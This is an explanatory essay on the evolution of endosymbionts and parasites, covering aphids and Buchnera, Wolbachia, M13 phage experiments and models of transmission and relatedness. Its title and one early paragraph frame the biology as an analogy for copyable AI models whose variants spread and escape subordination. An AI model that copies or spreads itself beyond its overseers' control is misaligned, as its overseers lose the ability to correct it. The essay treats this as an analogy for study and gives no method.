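# What endosymbiosis and parasite evolution suggest about keeping replicating agents subordinate

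## Replicators that live inside hosts, and what subordination means

Many organisms contain things that can multiply inside them. Aphids, which are small sap-feeding insects, house a bacterium called *Buchnera* in specialised cells. The single-celled pond organism *Paramecium bursaria* carries green algae. Almost every animal and plant cell contains mitochondria, the descendants of a free-living bacterium. The chromosomes of most species include stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Symbiosis, a term that goes back to the nineteenth-century botanist Anton de Bary, means unlike organisms living together, whether the association is harmful or helpful.

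Aphids and *Buchnera* have evolved together for millions of years, and the bacterium still supplies the amino acids that sap lacks. This is puzzling because the variant that copies itself fastest inside a host leaves the most copies there. A *Buchnera* cell that makes amino acids for its aphid uses material it could have put into dividing, so a mutant that stopped supplying them should crowd out its neighbours. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) compares the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which the immediate gain from cheating outweighs the delayed gain from cooperating. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives in the cells of a wide range of insects, can harm its hosts. It reaches the next generation only through females, and some strains kill the male embryos of infected mothers.

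People who work on AI safety have begun to ask a similar question about AI systems, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy, alter and run on other machines. If the alterations carry over to later copies and some versions spread more than others, selection acts on those versions whether or not anyone planned it.

### The basic terms

A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself, with differences that the copies inherit, such as a bacterium or a single gene. A host is the larger unit within which a replicator multiplies, and can be a cell, an organism or a genome. An aphid is host to *Buchnera*, and the aphid's genome is host to any DNA that moves around within it. A symbiont is an organism that lives in close association with a host, whether it helps or harms the host. An endosymbiont is a symbiont that lives inside the host's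 cells or body, as *Buchnera* and the male-killing *Wolbachia* both do. Gerardo and Hurst (2017), in *Q&A*, add that a symbiont stays for a considerable part of the host's life and reproduces many times within a host generation. This excludes most agents of infectious disease, which multiply, spread and then disappear from the old host.

Replicators reach new hosts by two routes. In vertical transmission, a host passes them to its offspring, as a mother aphid passes on *Buchnera*. In horizontal transmission, they move between hosts that are not parent and offspring. Every young bobtail squid, for example, picks up its light-producing *Vibrio* bacteria from the sea.

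The transmission route matters because selection works at two levels. Within-host selection favors the replicators that copy themselves fastest among those sharing a host. Between-host selection consists of differences in survival and reproduction among hosts that carry different replicators. A *Buchnera* mutant that kept more amino acids for itself would spread within its aphid, but the aphid would have few offspring. Because *Buchnera* passes only from mother to offspring, the mutant would then reach few new hosts.

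Relatedness measures how much more genetically similar the replicators in one host are than replicators drawn at random from the whole population. It is high if all the bacteria in a host descend from one founder, and near zero if each host picks up its bacteria from the whole population. A bottleneck is a stage at which only a few replicators pass into the next host, as when a handful of bacteria enter an egg. A few founders carry little genetic variation, so selection within the host is weak. *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* (Leeks, dos Santos and West, 2019) treats relatedness as a cause separate from the route of transmission. When unrelated symbionts share a host, one that does not help can still live off the host its neighbours keep healthy.

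Defection is a heritable change that helps a replicator make more copies of itself but harms its host. The word doesn't imply intention, and neither does "selfish", which biologists use to describe DNA that spreads this way.

### Benefit, dependence and subordination

The word "mutualism" often covers three separate facts about a partnership, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Mutual benefit means that each partner survives and reproduces better with the other than without it. Researchers usually test this for hosts by removing the symbiont and comparing treated with untreated animals, but the results can mislead. Gerardo and Hurst point out that the antibiotic tetracycline also impairs mitochondria, so a treated insect may do badly for reasons other than losing its bacteria. A host whose ancestors adapted to a microbe's presence may also suffer when the microbe is removed, even if the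 microbe never helped it. The benefit to symbionts often goes untested. Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, reviewed the supposed advantages of living in a host, such as food and shelter from competitors, and concluded that nobody knows whether most microbial symbionts benefit.

*Paramecium bursaria* and its alga *Chlorella* are an exception, since experimenters can separate them and grow each alone. The alga gives up an estimated 57 per cent of the carbon it fixes, mostly as the sugar maltose, and receives nitrogen in return. Hosts with algae outgrow hosts without them in bright light, but in the dark the algae are a net burden. In the experiments that Sørensen and colleagues review, the alga never grew faster inside the host than outside, at any light level. The host also controls how many algae it holds, keeping the most in dim light and fewer in darkness or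 strong light. According to a mathematical model of the exchange, this pattern minimises the nitrogen the host gives up for each unit of carbon. If photosynthesis stops altogether, the host eventually digests or expels its algae. Corals show a similar asymmetry, with algae that double in about 3 days when free but take 70 to 100 days inside the coral.

In a pond, however, the *Paramecium* may shield its algae from damaging light and from viruses, which are absent from a laboratory flask. Whether the algae benefit therefore depends on what they are compared with. Law and Dieckmann, in a 1998 model that Sørensen and colleagues discuss, considered a free-living species that a host captures and exploits. If defence against capture reduces reproduction enough, captives can out-reproduce their free relatives, and vertical transmission then benefits both species. The captured species would still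 have done best if the host did not exist.

Mutual dependence means that neither partner can live or reproduce without the other. Aphids and *Buchnera* are mutually dependent. The tubeworm *Riftia* needs its bacteria, but the bacteria have a free-living stage, and the bobtail squid and its *Vibrio* can each live without the other. *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses* (Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale, 2025) distinguishes dependence from what it calls reproductive cohesion, the degree to which partners reproduce as a unit. Fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them cannot complete their life cycles without each other, but they don't reproduce as a unit. In the paper's model of a young endosymbiosis, dependence evolves faster than cohesion.

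Many large comparisons also measure dependence. In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) analysed 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria and found that hosts lost the most fitness when the symbionts removed were ones that supplied nutrients and passed from parent to offspring. The finding does not show whether those hosts do any better than their ancestors did before the bacteria arrived.

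A replicator is subordinate when the host limits its copying and selection has shaped its traits to help the host reproduce. The alga *Chlorella* comes close to this, since its host regulates its numbers and takes much of its carbon. Laboratory growth rates show no benefit to the alga, and in some strains each species can still live alone. Subordination therefore doesn't require that the replicator benefit or that either partner depend on the other.

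Dependence can also exist without subordination. Many plasmids, small rings of DNA that live in bacteria, carry genes for a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antidote, so a cell that loses the plasmid dies. The cell needs the plasmid only because of the toxin the plasmid makes it produce. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) counts such systems among the ways symbionts keep themselves in their hosts.

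### How partners become inseparable without gaining

The parasitic wasp *Asobara tabida*, which lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae, cannot produce mature eggs without the bacterium *Wolbachia*. In *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* (2001), Dedeine and co-workers found *Wolbachia* in every individual they tested from 13 populations, and females that had lost it after antibiotic treatment produced no mature eggs. The same treatment did not harm egg production in *Asobara citri*, a close relative that carries no *Wolbachia*, so poisoning by the drug is an unlikely explanation.

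Each wasp carries three strains of the bacterium. To find out which one females need to produce eggs, Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2004), in *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis*, gave young wasps antibiotic doses too low to clear the infection, so that some strains disappeared by chance. They then bred lines with different combinations of strains. Twelve generations later, females in all four surviving lines, including one with only the strain *wAtab3*, carried about 255 eggs each. A full dose of antibiotic reduced the count to zero in every line. In earlier work, cured females were normal in size, weight and activity, and cured males were fertile.

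The wasp's ancestors must have made eggs before they acquired this strain, so the dependence evolved later. Dedeine and colleagues consider several ways it could have arisen. The bacterium may leave a toxin in every egg, and only daughters that inherit the bacterium have the antidote. Or it may have brought a gene that duplicated a host function, and the redundant host gene then decayed. Or the infection may have disturbed the activity of the wasp's egg-making genes, and selection favoured mutations that corrected the disturbance, so the genes now work properly only when the bacterium is present. A wasp could in principle evolve resistance to a toxin and lose the infection, but the dependence is probably permanent if the wasp's own genes have changed.

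Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, calls such partnerships "addictive symbiosis" and proposes a way to recognise them. If a host needs its symbiont for a process much older than the partnership, the symbiont probably created the need. For example, leafhoppers that lose their bacteria produce embryos without abdominal segments, though insects were forming segments long before leafhoppers had these bacteria. Laboratory amoebas provide more direct evidence. A strain of bacteria killed most of them, and the survivors' descendants could not live without it.

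Such histories are probably common, because many partnerships seem to have begun with one side exploiting the other. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, write that newly acquired endosymbionts of arthropods tend to be parasitic. Sørensen and colleagues cite a reconstruction that traced 32 of 42 beneficial bacterial symbionts to parasitic ancestors and only 9 to mutualists. The host can also be the exploiter. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024), in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, argue that a host with enough control over a useful microbe can establish a symbiosis that benefits only the host and harms the microbe.

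None of this proves that a given host is no better off. Dedeine and colleagues leave open the possibility that *Wolbachia* at first raised the wasp's egg production, and no ancestral wasp survives for comparison. Gerardo and Hurst note that biologists rarely know how well either partner did at the start. But a lack of progress is at least plausible in theory. In the model by Lynch and colleagues, host and symbiont cannot live apart, each evolves to extract more from the other, and the host often ends up where it began.

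### Joining relatives and joining strangers

Some partners become a single organism. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) describe the major transitions in evolution as events in which individuals that could once replicate independently came to cooperate in a new, more complex life form. The review *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* adds that the new individual must have little conflict left among its parts.

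The biologist David Queller divided these transitions into two kinds. Fraternal transitions join relatives, as when cells formed multicellular bodies or insects formed colonies with sterile workers. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners, which need not end up equal despite the name. The standard example is the union of a host cell with the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, relatives join mainly for economies of scale, while unrelated partners join mainly because each can do something the other cannot.

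Kinship explains why the cells of a body cooperate, but it cannot explain cooperation between a host and its symbionts. The cells of a body normally descend from one fertilised egg, so a liver cell that leaves no descendants still promotes copies of its genes in the eggs or sperm. A bacterium and an aphid have no such shared genetic stake. The theorist Steven Frank, whose argument Sørensen and colleagues summarise, also ruled out reciprocity as a general explanation, because it requires partners to recognise each other and remember past dealings. Something else has to tie the partners' fates together, such as inheritance through the same egg or a host that polices its symbionts. Relatedness among the symbionts in one host still matters.

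### Six questions for each case

Herre and co-workers proposed that several factors reduce conflict between hosts and symbionts, including vertical transmission, genetically uniform symbionts and barriers to living outside the host. Sørensen and colleagues judge these factors helpful but neither necessary nor sufficient. The model by Lynch and colleagues adds the pace of evolution and host population size. Together with host control, these factors lead to six questions.

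1. How does the replicator pass between hosts? Vertical transmission ties its success to the host's offspring. The root bacteria of legumes and the *Vibrio* of squid arrive horizontally, though, and both partnerships are stable.

2. How varied are the copies in one host? Fast-copying variants can displace helpful ones only where the two meet, so mixed populations give defection more opportunity than uniform ones.

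3. Which partner holds the machinery of copying? *Paramecium* regulates the division of its algae, and mitochondria rely on genes in the cell's nucleus. A replicator equipped to copy itself unaided leaves its host fewer points at which to intervene.

4. Can the replicator live elsewhere? Brockhurst and colleagues describe two ways in which it loses the ability. Genes useful only outside may decay from disuse, which is slow, or the very mutations that improve life inside may reduce fitness outside, which can happen fast. In *Vibrio fischeri*, the squid's symbiont, mutations in a single regulatory gene had both effects.

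5. How fast does the replicator vary compared with the host? Bacteria pass through many generations during one host lifetime. Lynch and colleagues find that higher mutation rates and quicker turnover in the symbiont both favour exploitation of the host.

6. How many hosts can selection act on? In a small host population, chance can override differences in host survival and reproduction, so between-host selection loses its grip. Lynch and colleagues find a critical host population size below which even a strictly vertical symbiont evolves to exploit its host.

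## When selection between hosts outweighs selection inside them

Biologists long explained helpful symbionts by how they reach new hosts. On this view, vertical transmission (from parent to offspring) aligns the partners' interests because the symbiont depends on the host's offspring, while horizontal transmission makes their interests diverge. In *Costs, Benefits, Parasites and Mutualists*, Newman, Gillis and Hager (2022) use a mathematical model to argue that fungi that live inside grasses and spread only through the grass's seed are very unlikely to be parasites, because parasitism requires at least some horizontal transmission.

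Comparisons across species fit the older claim fairly well. In the partnerships that Fisher and colleagues analysed, removing a vertically transmitted symbiont cut host fitness by 52 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a horizontally transmitted one. The gap was wider for symbionts that supply nutrients, at 61 per cent compared with 19. But aphids reliably pass the defensive bacterium *Regiella insecticola* to their young, and they suffer no appreciable loss of fitness without it. The comparison also left out bacteria that manipulate their hosts' reproduction, such as some *Wolbachia*, so it excluded many of the most likely counterexamples.

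A larger difficulty is that vertical transmission has two effects, either of which could produce the pattern. It makes the symbiont's future depend on the host's offspring, and it keeps strains from different hosts apart, so the symbionts in one host stay closely related. Leeks and colleagues point out that earlier models rarely separated the two effects. Some models of transmission allowed only one strain per host, which rules out conflict among symbionts, while models of relatedness usually left out the route of transmission.

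### How much a symbiont should help

Their own model includes both. Each symbiont spends a share x of its resources, between 0 and 1, on something that benefits the host, such as making an amino acid. A fraction λ of new hosts get their symbionts horizontally, from the population at large, and the rest get them from a parent. Every new host starts with k founders. The host's survival is proportional to the average help it receives, raised to the power s, and its fecundity is proportional to the same average, raised to the power f. If s = 1, twice the help means twice the survival.

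A symbiont's success is the product of its share of the host and the host's own success. The share depends on how its x compares with the average in the host, since a symbiont that gives less than its neighbours outgrows them. The host's success counts differently on the two routes. Vertically transmitted symbionts gain when the host survives and when it has more young. Horizontally transmitted ones gain only from survival, because a host that lives longer has more time to release them. Averaged over both routes, the weight on the host's success is

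A = f(1 − λ) + s.

Now suppose that every symbiont in the population gives x, and one gives slightly more. It loses ground to its neighbours at a rate of 1/(1 − x). All the symbionts in the host gain, at a rate of A/x from the host's better survival and fecundity, and of 1/(1 − x) from the share that the more helpful symbiont gives up. Those gains count for the helper's genes only in proportion to relatedness, R. At the stable level of help, x∗, the loss and the weighted gain are equal:

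1/(1 − x∗) = R [A/x∗ + 1/(1 − x∗)], which gives x∗ = RA / (RA + 1 − R).

Relatedness depends in turn on how symbionts travel. If all transmission is horizontal, R is 1/k, the chance that two symbionts in a host descend from the same founder. If all of it is vertical, R eventually reaches 1 however many founders each offspring receives, because no newcomers arrive and chance losses leave a single lineage. In general R = 1/(1 + λ(k − 1)), and putting this into the expression for x∗ gives

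x∗ = A / (A + (k − 1)λ).

With s = f = 1 and ten founders per host, the level of help falls quickly as horizontal transmission rises:

| Horizontal share λ | Relatedness R | Stable level of help x∗ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With one founder per host, the term (k − 1)λ disappears and x∗ is 1 even when all transmission is horizontal. A symbiont that never passes from a host to its offspring can therefore evolve to help as much as possible, which is the opposite of what one would predict from the transmission route alone.

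### Why relatedness usually matters more than the route

In the table, raising λ both weakens the link to host fecundity and lowers relatedness, but we can use the formula to vary each separately. At λ = 0.1, help (x∗) is 0.68. If λ rises to 1 while relatedness stays at 0.53, help drops only to 0.53, whereas if relatedness falls to 0.10 while λ stays at 0.1, help drops to 0.17.

Leeks and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across the whole range of values. A small change in the transmission route affected help more than a small change in relatedness only when more than three quarters of transmission was horizontal, f was more than four times s, and relatedness was strictly between 0 and 1. They then let the route determine relatedness, as it does in nature. Most of the route's influence on help came through relatedness, unless transmission was mainly horizontal and help raised fecundity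 faster than survival.

In the model, vertical transmission does favour help, as the older claim held, mainly because it stops unrelated symbionts from meeting. It does so less reliably when hosts start with many founders. Leeks and colleagues say that mostly vertical transmission always keeps relatedness high, but their formula supports this only when λ(k − 1) is small. With 100 founders, 10 per cent horizontal transmission lowers relatedness to 0.09 and help to 0.16.

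Relatedness also doesn't lead selection to favour help that brings the symbionts no benefit. If λ = 1 and s = 0, the symbionts gain nothing from the host's offspring and their help doesn't lengthen the host's life, so A is zero. Unrelated symbionts then evolve to give no help. For a clone, every level of help does equally well, so selection doesn't favour any particular level. The published analysis excludes this case by assuming that s is above zero. Cholera-like infections may be an example, since the microbe might spread just as well from a dying host as from a healthy one.

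The single-founder result looks stronger than it is because, in the model, helping reduces only a symbiont's share relative to its neighbours. Members of a clone all help equally, so none of them loses share. If helping also reduced the number of symbionts the host releases, in proportion to 1 − x, a horizontally transmitted clone with s = 1 would leave descendants in proportion to x(1 − x), which is greatest at x = 0.5. Having a single founder would then favour substantial but not complete help.

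Leeks and colleagues checked the formulas by simulating individual hosts and symbionts. In some runs the symbionts settled at the predicted level of help, but in others they reached it and then split into strains that helped to different degrees, usually including one that gave the minimum. In one run, the population approached x = 0.25 and split between generations 2,500 and 5,000. The researchers propose that hosts carrying only unhelpful symbionts tend to die, so unhelpful strains survive mostly in hosts that also carry helpful strains they can exploit. Helpful strains more often share hosts with others of the same strain, where helping benefits them. The average level of help usually rose after a split, so a population can look cooperative on average while permanently carrying a strain that gives the minimum.

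### When the number of hosts is limited

Those formulas assume infinitely many hosts, so chance cannot override selection between hosts. Lynch and colleagues instead consider a finite number of hosts, N, each with K symbionts. Host and symbiont cannot live without each other. In each generation, a host takes in one symbiont from the rest of the population with probability m. Each of the many sites in the symbiont's genome carries either a variant that helps the host or one that doesn't. A helpful variant raises the host's fitness by a proportion α and lowers the symbiont's growth, relative to others in the same host, by a proportion β.

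The first case has no migration between hosts. A mutant symbiont that withholds help from its host grows faster than its helpful neighbours and may take over the host. In a host with K symbionts, a withholding mutant is about e^(2βK) times as likely to replace helpful symbionts as a helpful mutant is to replace withholding ones. But a helpful type that fills one host is about e^(2αN) times as likely as a withholding type to spread from there to all N hosts. The two factors cancel when αN = βK. The symbiont evolves to help if there are more hosts than that and to exploit its host if there are fewer, even though it passes only from parent to offspring.

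Migration gives withholding types a second way to spread. A withholding immigrant takes over a helpful host more often than a helpful immigrant takes over a withholding one, and the difference comes to about 2β per arrival. Withholding types therefore gain 2βm in each generation by infecting new hosts, and lose α because their hosts reproduce less. The symbiont evolves toward helping, and so toward subordination, only if

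N > βK / (α − 2βm).

When 2βm is at least α, infection spreads withholding types at least as fast as selection between hosts removes them, so selection between hosts cannot outweigh selection inside them, however many hosts there are.

If α and β are equal and each host carries 1,000 symbionts, the threshold is 1,000 hosts without migration. It rises to 10,000 at m = 0.45, and at m = 0.5 or above no number of hosts is enough. Even m = 0.5 is a small amount of mixing, with one immigrant for every 2,000 resident symbionts. But the outcome depends heavily on how much the symbiont gives up by helping. If β is a tenth of α, 100 hosts are enough without migration, and 125 are enough even when every host receives an immigrant in every generation. If β is ten times α, the threshold is 10,000 hosts without migration, and at m = 0.05 no number is enough.

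The symbiont switches more sharply at the threshold when selection is stronger in absolute terms. With 1,000 symbionts per host, no migration, and α and β both at 0.01, the formula of Lynch and colleagues gives helpful variants at 12 per cent of sites with 900 hosts and at 88 per cent with 1,100. With α and β both at 0.0001, helpful variants occupy 45 per cent of sites with 100 hosts and 86 per cent with 10,000, because chance dominates at both levels. A partnership under strong selection could therefore turn from help to exploitation after a modest fall in host numbers. Lynch and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why mutualisms are often precarious.

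Other work supports the threshold. In 1983, the population geneticist Motoo Kimura derived an equivalent one for altruists living in groups of a single species. The threshold is compatible with Newman and colleagues' claim because the two concern different situations. A vertically transmitted fungus that lowers its host's reproduction will dwindle if uninfected grasses grow alongside and out-reproduce the infected ones. If every host carries the symbiont and cannot live without it, there are no uninfected competitors, and the symbiont can come to exploit the whole population.

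### Fast mutation, stalemates and enslaved hosts

The threshold doesn't depend on the mutation rate when mutations are rare, because each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. Faster mutation then speeds up evolution without changing where it ends. When mutations are frequent, several spread at once and interfere with each other. If two lineages acquire helpful variants at different sites, only one lineage can take over, because the genomes in the model don't recombine. In simulations, Lynch and colleagues found that this interference raises the number of hosts needed for help to evolve and can turn a cooperative outcome into an exploitative one. The effect grows with the symbiont's mutation rate, β and the number of symbionts per host.

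Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2021), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, reached a similar result with a different model. Their replicators live in groups that split in two when they reach a maximum size, with no migration between groups. Larger groups and faster mutation both favoured cheating. In their earlier simulations of primitive cells, doubling the group size had roughly the same effect as quadrupling the mutation rate, but this ratio is not universal. As selection weakened, the mutation rate mattered less for a trait that varies by degrees and more for an all-or-nothing trait.

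Lynch and colleagues show that lengthening the host's generation has the same effect as raising the symbiont's mutation and migration rates by the same factor. In the example with equal α and β, an m of 0.05 does little harm to a short-lived host. In a host that lives ten times as long, the effective m is 0.5, at which no number of hosts is enough. A symbiont can also strengthen selection inside its host by making the host hold more symbionts, for instance by enlarging the host cell, because selection is more efficient in a larger group.

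The host evolves too. Selection favors hosts that extract more from their symbionts, whatever the symbionts do. When migration is frequent, the symbionts also evolve to extract more from the host. If both evolve equally far and each step changes the host's fitness by the same amount, the host's gains and losses cancel, and it reproduces exactly as well as it did before either began to evolve. An observer who saw two closely adapted partners drawing resources from each other might reasonably conclude that both benefit.

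In the model, a host can enslave its symbiont, meaning that selection between hosts turns the symbiont into a provider, but a symbiont cannot enslave its host. All the symbionts competing inside one host live with the same host traits, so a host that fed them better would raise every competitor's growth equally and favour none. Selection between hosts also works against any host that gives more away. Lynch and colleagues find it hard to see how a model could let symbionts enslave hosts, because selection on hosts ultimately determines which symbionts survive.

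That conclusion follows from the model's structure and doesn't rule out such a route in nature. Every host in the model always carries symbionts, so a symbiont cannot gain by killing hosts that lose it. Plasmids that carry a toxin and its antidote do gain this way, and so change which hosts survive. The wasp *Asobara tabida*, which needs *Wolbachia* to make eggs, may be another case in which a symbiont's presence altered selection on the host's genes.

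### Where the models agree, and what they leave out

Both models predict that strictly vertical symbionts in a very large host population evolve to help, and that mixing symbionts from different hosts undermines this. They differ most over small host populations, where only Lynch and colleagues predict that vertical transmission fails. They also differ in which number of symbionts matters. The formula of Leeks and colleagues depends on the number of founders, k, regardless of how much each founder multiplies. The threshold depends on the number living in the host, K, because each symbiont can produce defecting mutants and selection is more effective in a larger group.

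The two models seem to disagree about horizontal transmission partly because they define it differently. In the first, λ is the fraction of hosts whose founders all come from outside, while in the second, m is the chance that an established host receives one newcomer. The first model produces the most helpful horizontal symbionts when each host starts with a single outside founder, a life cycle that doesn't occur in the second. The models also assume different benefit curves. Leeks and colleagues make host survival proportional to a power of the help received, so a host with no help dies and even a very small amount of help is extremely valuable. Some help therefore always evolves when s is above zero. In the other model, each additional unit of help brings the same proportional benefit α, so help keeps declining once selection favours exploitation.

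Neither curve is likely to hold over the full range. A host can use only so much of an amino acid, and Lynch and colleagues accept that benefits may level off while the symbiont's costs keep rising linearly. Selection would then probably favor an intermediate level of help over either extreme.

Their assumption that each host holds one type of symbiont, except during brief takeovers, is reasonable for small groups, where a mutant soon spreads or vanishes. It fits less well where a host carries many thousands of symbionts and several strains persist side by side for generations. The assumption also creates a problem for the idea that relatedness guarantees cooperation. A survey of these model hosts at almost any moment would find near-identical symbionts within each one, even though the symbionts may have become exploiters through a long series of takeovers. Uniformity is therefore evidence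 that conflict is absent now, but it is weak evidence of how often defectors have won in the past.

Hosts in both models are also passive toward individual symbionts. Unlike legumes with their root bacteria, they neither choose good partners nor cut off bad ones. Shapiro and Turner (2014), in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*, show how much such behaviour could change the outcome. They modelled symbionts whose helpfulness and infectiousness rise together, which can happen because hosts admit the most helpful strains, because one gene affects both traits, or because the symbiont feeds on waste that would otherwise poison its host. Under those conditions, more opportunity for horizontal transmission favoured greater help. Vertical transmission could even hinder this, because it leaves fewer uninfected hosts for the helpful strains to infect. The analysis allows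 only one symbiont strain per host, so it leaves out the competition inside hosts that drives the other two models. It does show that horizontal transmission is harmful only where the traits that help a symbiont spread differ from those that help its host.

Both models treat the transmission route as given, although hosts can evolve to control it. Steven Frank pointed out in 1996 that hosts won't evolve vertical transmission just because it produces better symbionts. Symbionts take many generations to become more helpful, while stricter transmission reduces a host's reproduction at once, so hosts without it win out. *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis* (Patel and West, 2022) proposes an immediate benefit. Some bacteria make more toxins when they detect rival strains, so a host that keeps its bacteria closely related stops them from wasting resources on fighting each other. In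 the simplest version of the model, with relatedness starting at 0.1, a host does best to sacrifice 44 per cent of its reproduction to raise relatedness to 0.5. If relatedness starts at 0.5 or more, sacrificing reproduction for control brings no gain. In the paper's simulations, hosts almost always evolved either nearly complete control over transmission or almost none, and intermediate control was stable only in a narrow band between the two.

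## Symbioses evolved in the laboratory

Researchers can control some of the conditions that these models assume, such as how a symbiont reaches its next host and which hosts reproduce. The earliest experiments changed how symbionts that already lived in their hosts reached new ones. More recent experiments introduce a bacterium into a host it has never lived in and follow what happens.

### Changing the route between hosts

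Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, often burst the cells they multiply in. Filamentous phages such as f1 and M13 instead leak out of a living cell, and the cell's daughters inherit the infection. These phages therefore spread both vertically (from a cell to its daughters) and horizontally (to other cells), and an experimenter can restrict either route. In 1991, James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice did this with *Escherichia coli* and phages carrying a gene for antibiotic resistance, which made infection useful to the bacteria. Phages that spread mainly vertically evolved to benefit the bacteria more. In related work from the same period, phages confined to the vertical route stopped producing infectious particles. Some lost genes and persisted as rings of DNA inside the cell, while others inserted themselves into the bacterial chromosome.

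Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, describe that earlier work and report a larger test. They grew infected *E. coli* in the wells of plastic plates and moved a sample of each population to fresh medium every day for 20 days. At each transfer, uninfected bacteria of the original strain made up none, about 1 per cent, about half or all of the new bacterial population, depending on the treatment. Adding more uninfected cells gave the phage more opportunity for horizontal transmission. When all the bacteria were replaced, only the phage carried over from day to day, so the bacteria could not evolve. A fifth treatment had no phage. Each treatment had 18 populations.

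M13 began the experiment as a helpful symbiont, since infected bacteria grew faster than uninfected ones in these plates. After 20 days of purely horizontal transmission, in which the phages had to infect new bacteria every day, the growth of bacteria carrying them did not differ statistically from that of bacteria with the original phage or with none. The phage may have lost some of its benefit, but it had not become a parasite, although the usual view predicts that phages transmitted this way should become the most harmful. One possible reason is that a cell infected with M13 resists infection by a second M13 particle, so the phages in a cell normally descend from one founder. In the model by Leeks and colleagues, that is the condition under which a horizontally transmitted symbiont can still evolve to help.

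As a group, bacteria that evolved with phage grew faster than bacteria that evolved without it. Only those in the 1 per cent treatment significantly outgrew the original infected strain, and Shapiro and colleagues suggest that occasional horizontal transmission helps mutualism evolve. In Shapiro and Turner's model, this can happen if one phage trait aids both infection and host growth. The evidence is thin, however, because growth rates did not differ significantly among the three treatments where both partners could evolve, and nobody has identified such a trait.

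The phage also disappeared from 15 of the 18 populations that received no new bacteria. Those bacteria still grew fast, so at least part of the improvement must have been in the bacteria themselves. The phage was probably lost because its DNA does not always reach both daughter cells, and without new infections, a cell's descendants cannot regain it. When Shapiro and colleagues modelled the process, a helpful phage could die out even if cells retained it at a rate above 90 per cent, which suggests that vertical transmission ties a symbiont to its host's descendants only when the host passes it on reliably.

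The researchers then put evolved phages into the original bacteria. Phages that had evolved alongside bacteria slowed the original strain's growth and kept its final density below that of uninfected cells, but they did not harm the bacteria they had evolved with in these ways. Those bacteria had apparently become tolerant of a phage that was growing more harmful. Someone who measured the phage only in its current hosts would have called it a mutualist. In the treatments that received new bacteria, a phage that harmed newcomers more than its own hosts may have reduced the competition those hosts faced, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers also could not test the evolved bacteria without the phage, because the drug most likely to remove it also removes a plasmid the bacteria need to grow.

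The older prediction was better supported in jellyfish, which take up single-celled algae from seawater. In *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, Sachs and Wilcox (2005) passed algae from parent to offspring in one treatment and between unrelated hosts in the other. The algae passed between unrelated hosts multiplied faster inside the jellyfish and left them at a higher rate, and their hosts grew less and produced fewer young. The project's grant abstract, on the research funding database Grantome, gives two explanations for why such algae normally cooperate. Repeated association with the same host may favour helpful algae, or hosts may reward good algae and punish bad ones. The algae turned parasitic once the researchers broke the association, so any rewards or punishments were too weak to prevent parasitism under laboratory conditions.

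That does not explain why algae in the sea, which also arrive horizontally, are mostly helpful. Sachs and Wilcox found a trade-off between the harm algae did to their hosts and the algae's own fitness, which may limit how much algae can exploit their hosts. Algae from several sources can also share a jellyfish, unlike M13 in a bacterial cell. According to the model of Leeks and colleagues, this mixing would matter more than the route of transmission.

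Other symbionts have shifted in the same direction as the algae. In *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (2020), Herrera, Schuster and colleagues made an amoeba's bacterial symbionts depend on reaching new hosts. The bacteria became more infectious and more harmful, largely through changes in which genes were active. In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* (2014), transmitting a virus from plants to their offspring made the virus milder and the plants more resistant. The benefit of harming a host also depends on how many uninfected hosts remain. In the phage epidemics of *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* (2013), a virulent strain became more common while uninfected bacteria were plentiful. Once they became scarce, it still killed hosts that would otherwise have passed it to their daughter cells.

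Bull and Joel Sachs made two phages, f1 and IKe, share hosts for 50 rounds. Sharing hurt both at first. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* reports that by the end f1 was making 50 times as many copies and IKe 1,000 times as many, and that many phage coats contained both genomes. Two genomes in one coat enter the next cell together, so neither gains much by hindering the other's transmission.

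### Making *E. coli* into a stinkbug symbiont

The stinkbug *Plautia stali* carries a bacterium of the genus *Pantoea* in pouches along its gut. A mother smears the bacteria on her eggs, and the newly hatched nymphs suck them up. More than 70 per cent of nymphs with their normal symbiont become adults, but none without bacteria do. Koga, Moriyama and colleagues (2022), in *Single mutation makes Escherichia coli an insect mutualist*, replaced *Pantoea* with *E. coli*, which has no natural association with the insect. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the nymphs survived to adulthood, and these adults were small and brown instead of large and green. The *E. coli* still settled in the right pouches, and females passed some of it to their eggs, so selection could act on the partnership.

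A stinkbug takes about a month to mature, so the researchers could follow only about a dozen host generations. To make useful mutations likely in that time, they used a strain of *E. coli* that lacks a working copy of the DNA-repair gene *mutS* and therefore evolves about a hundred times as fast as normal at the molecular level. They kept 19 lines of this hypermutating strain and 18 control lines with a normal mutation rate.

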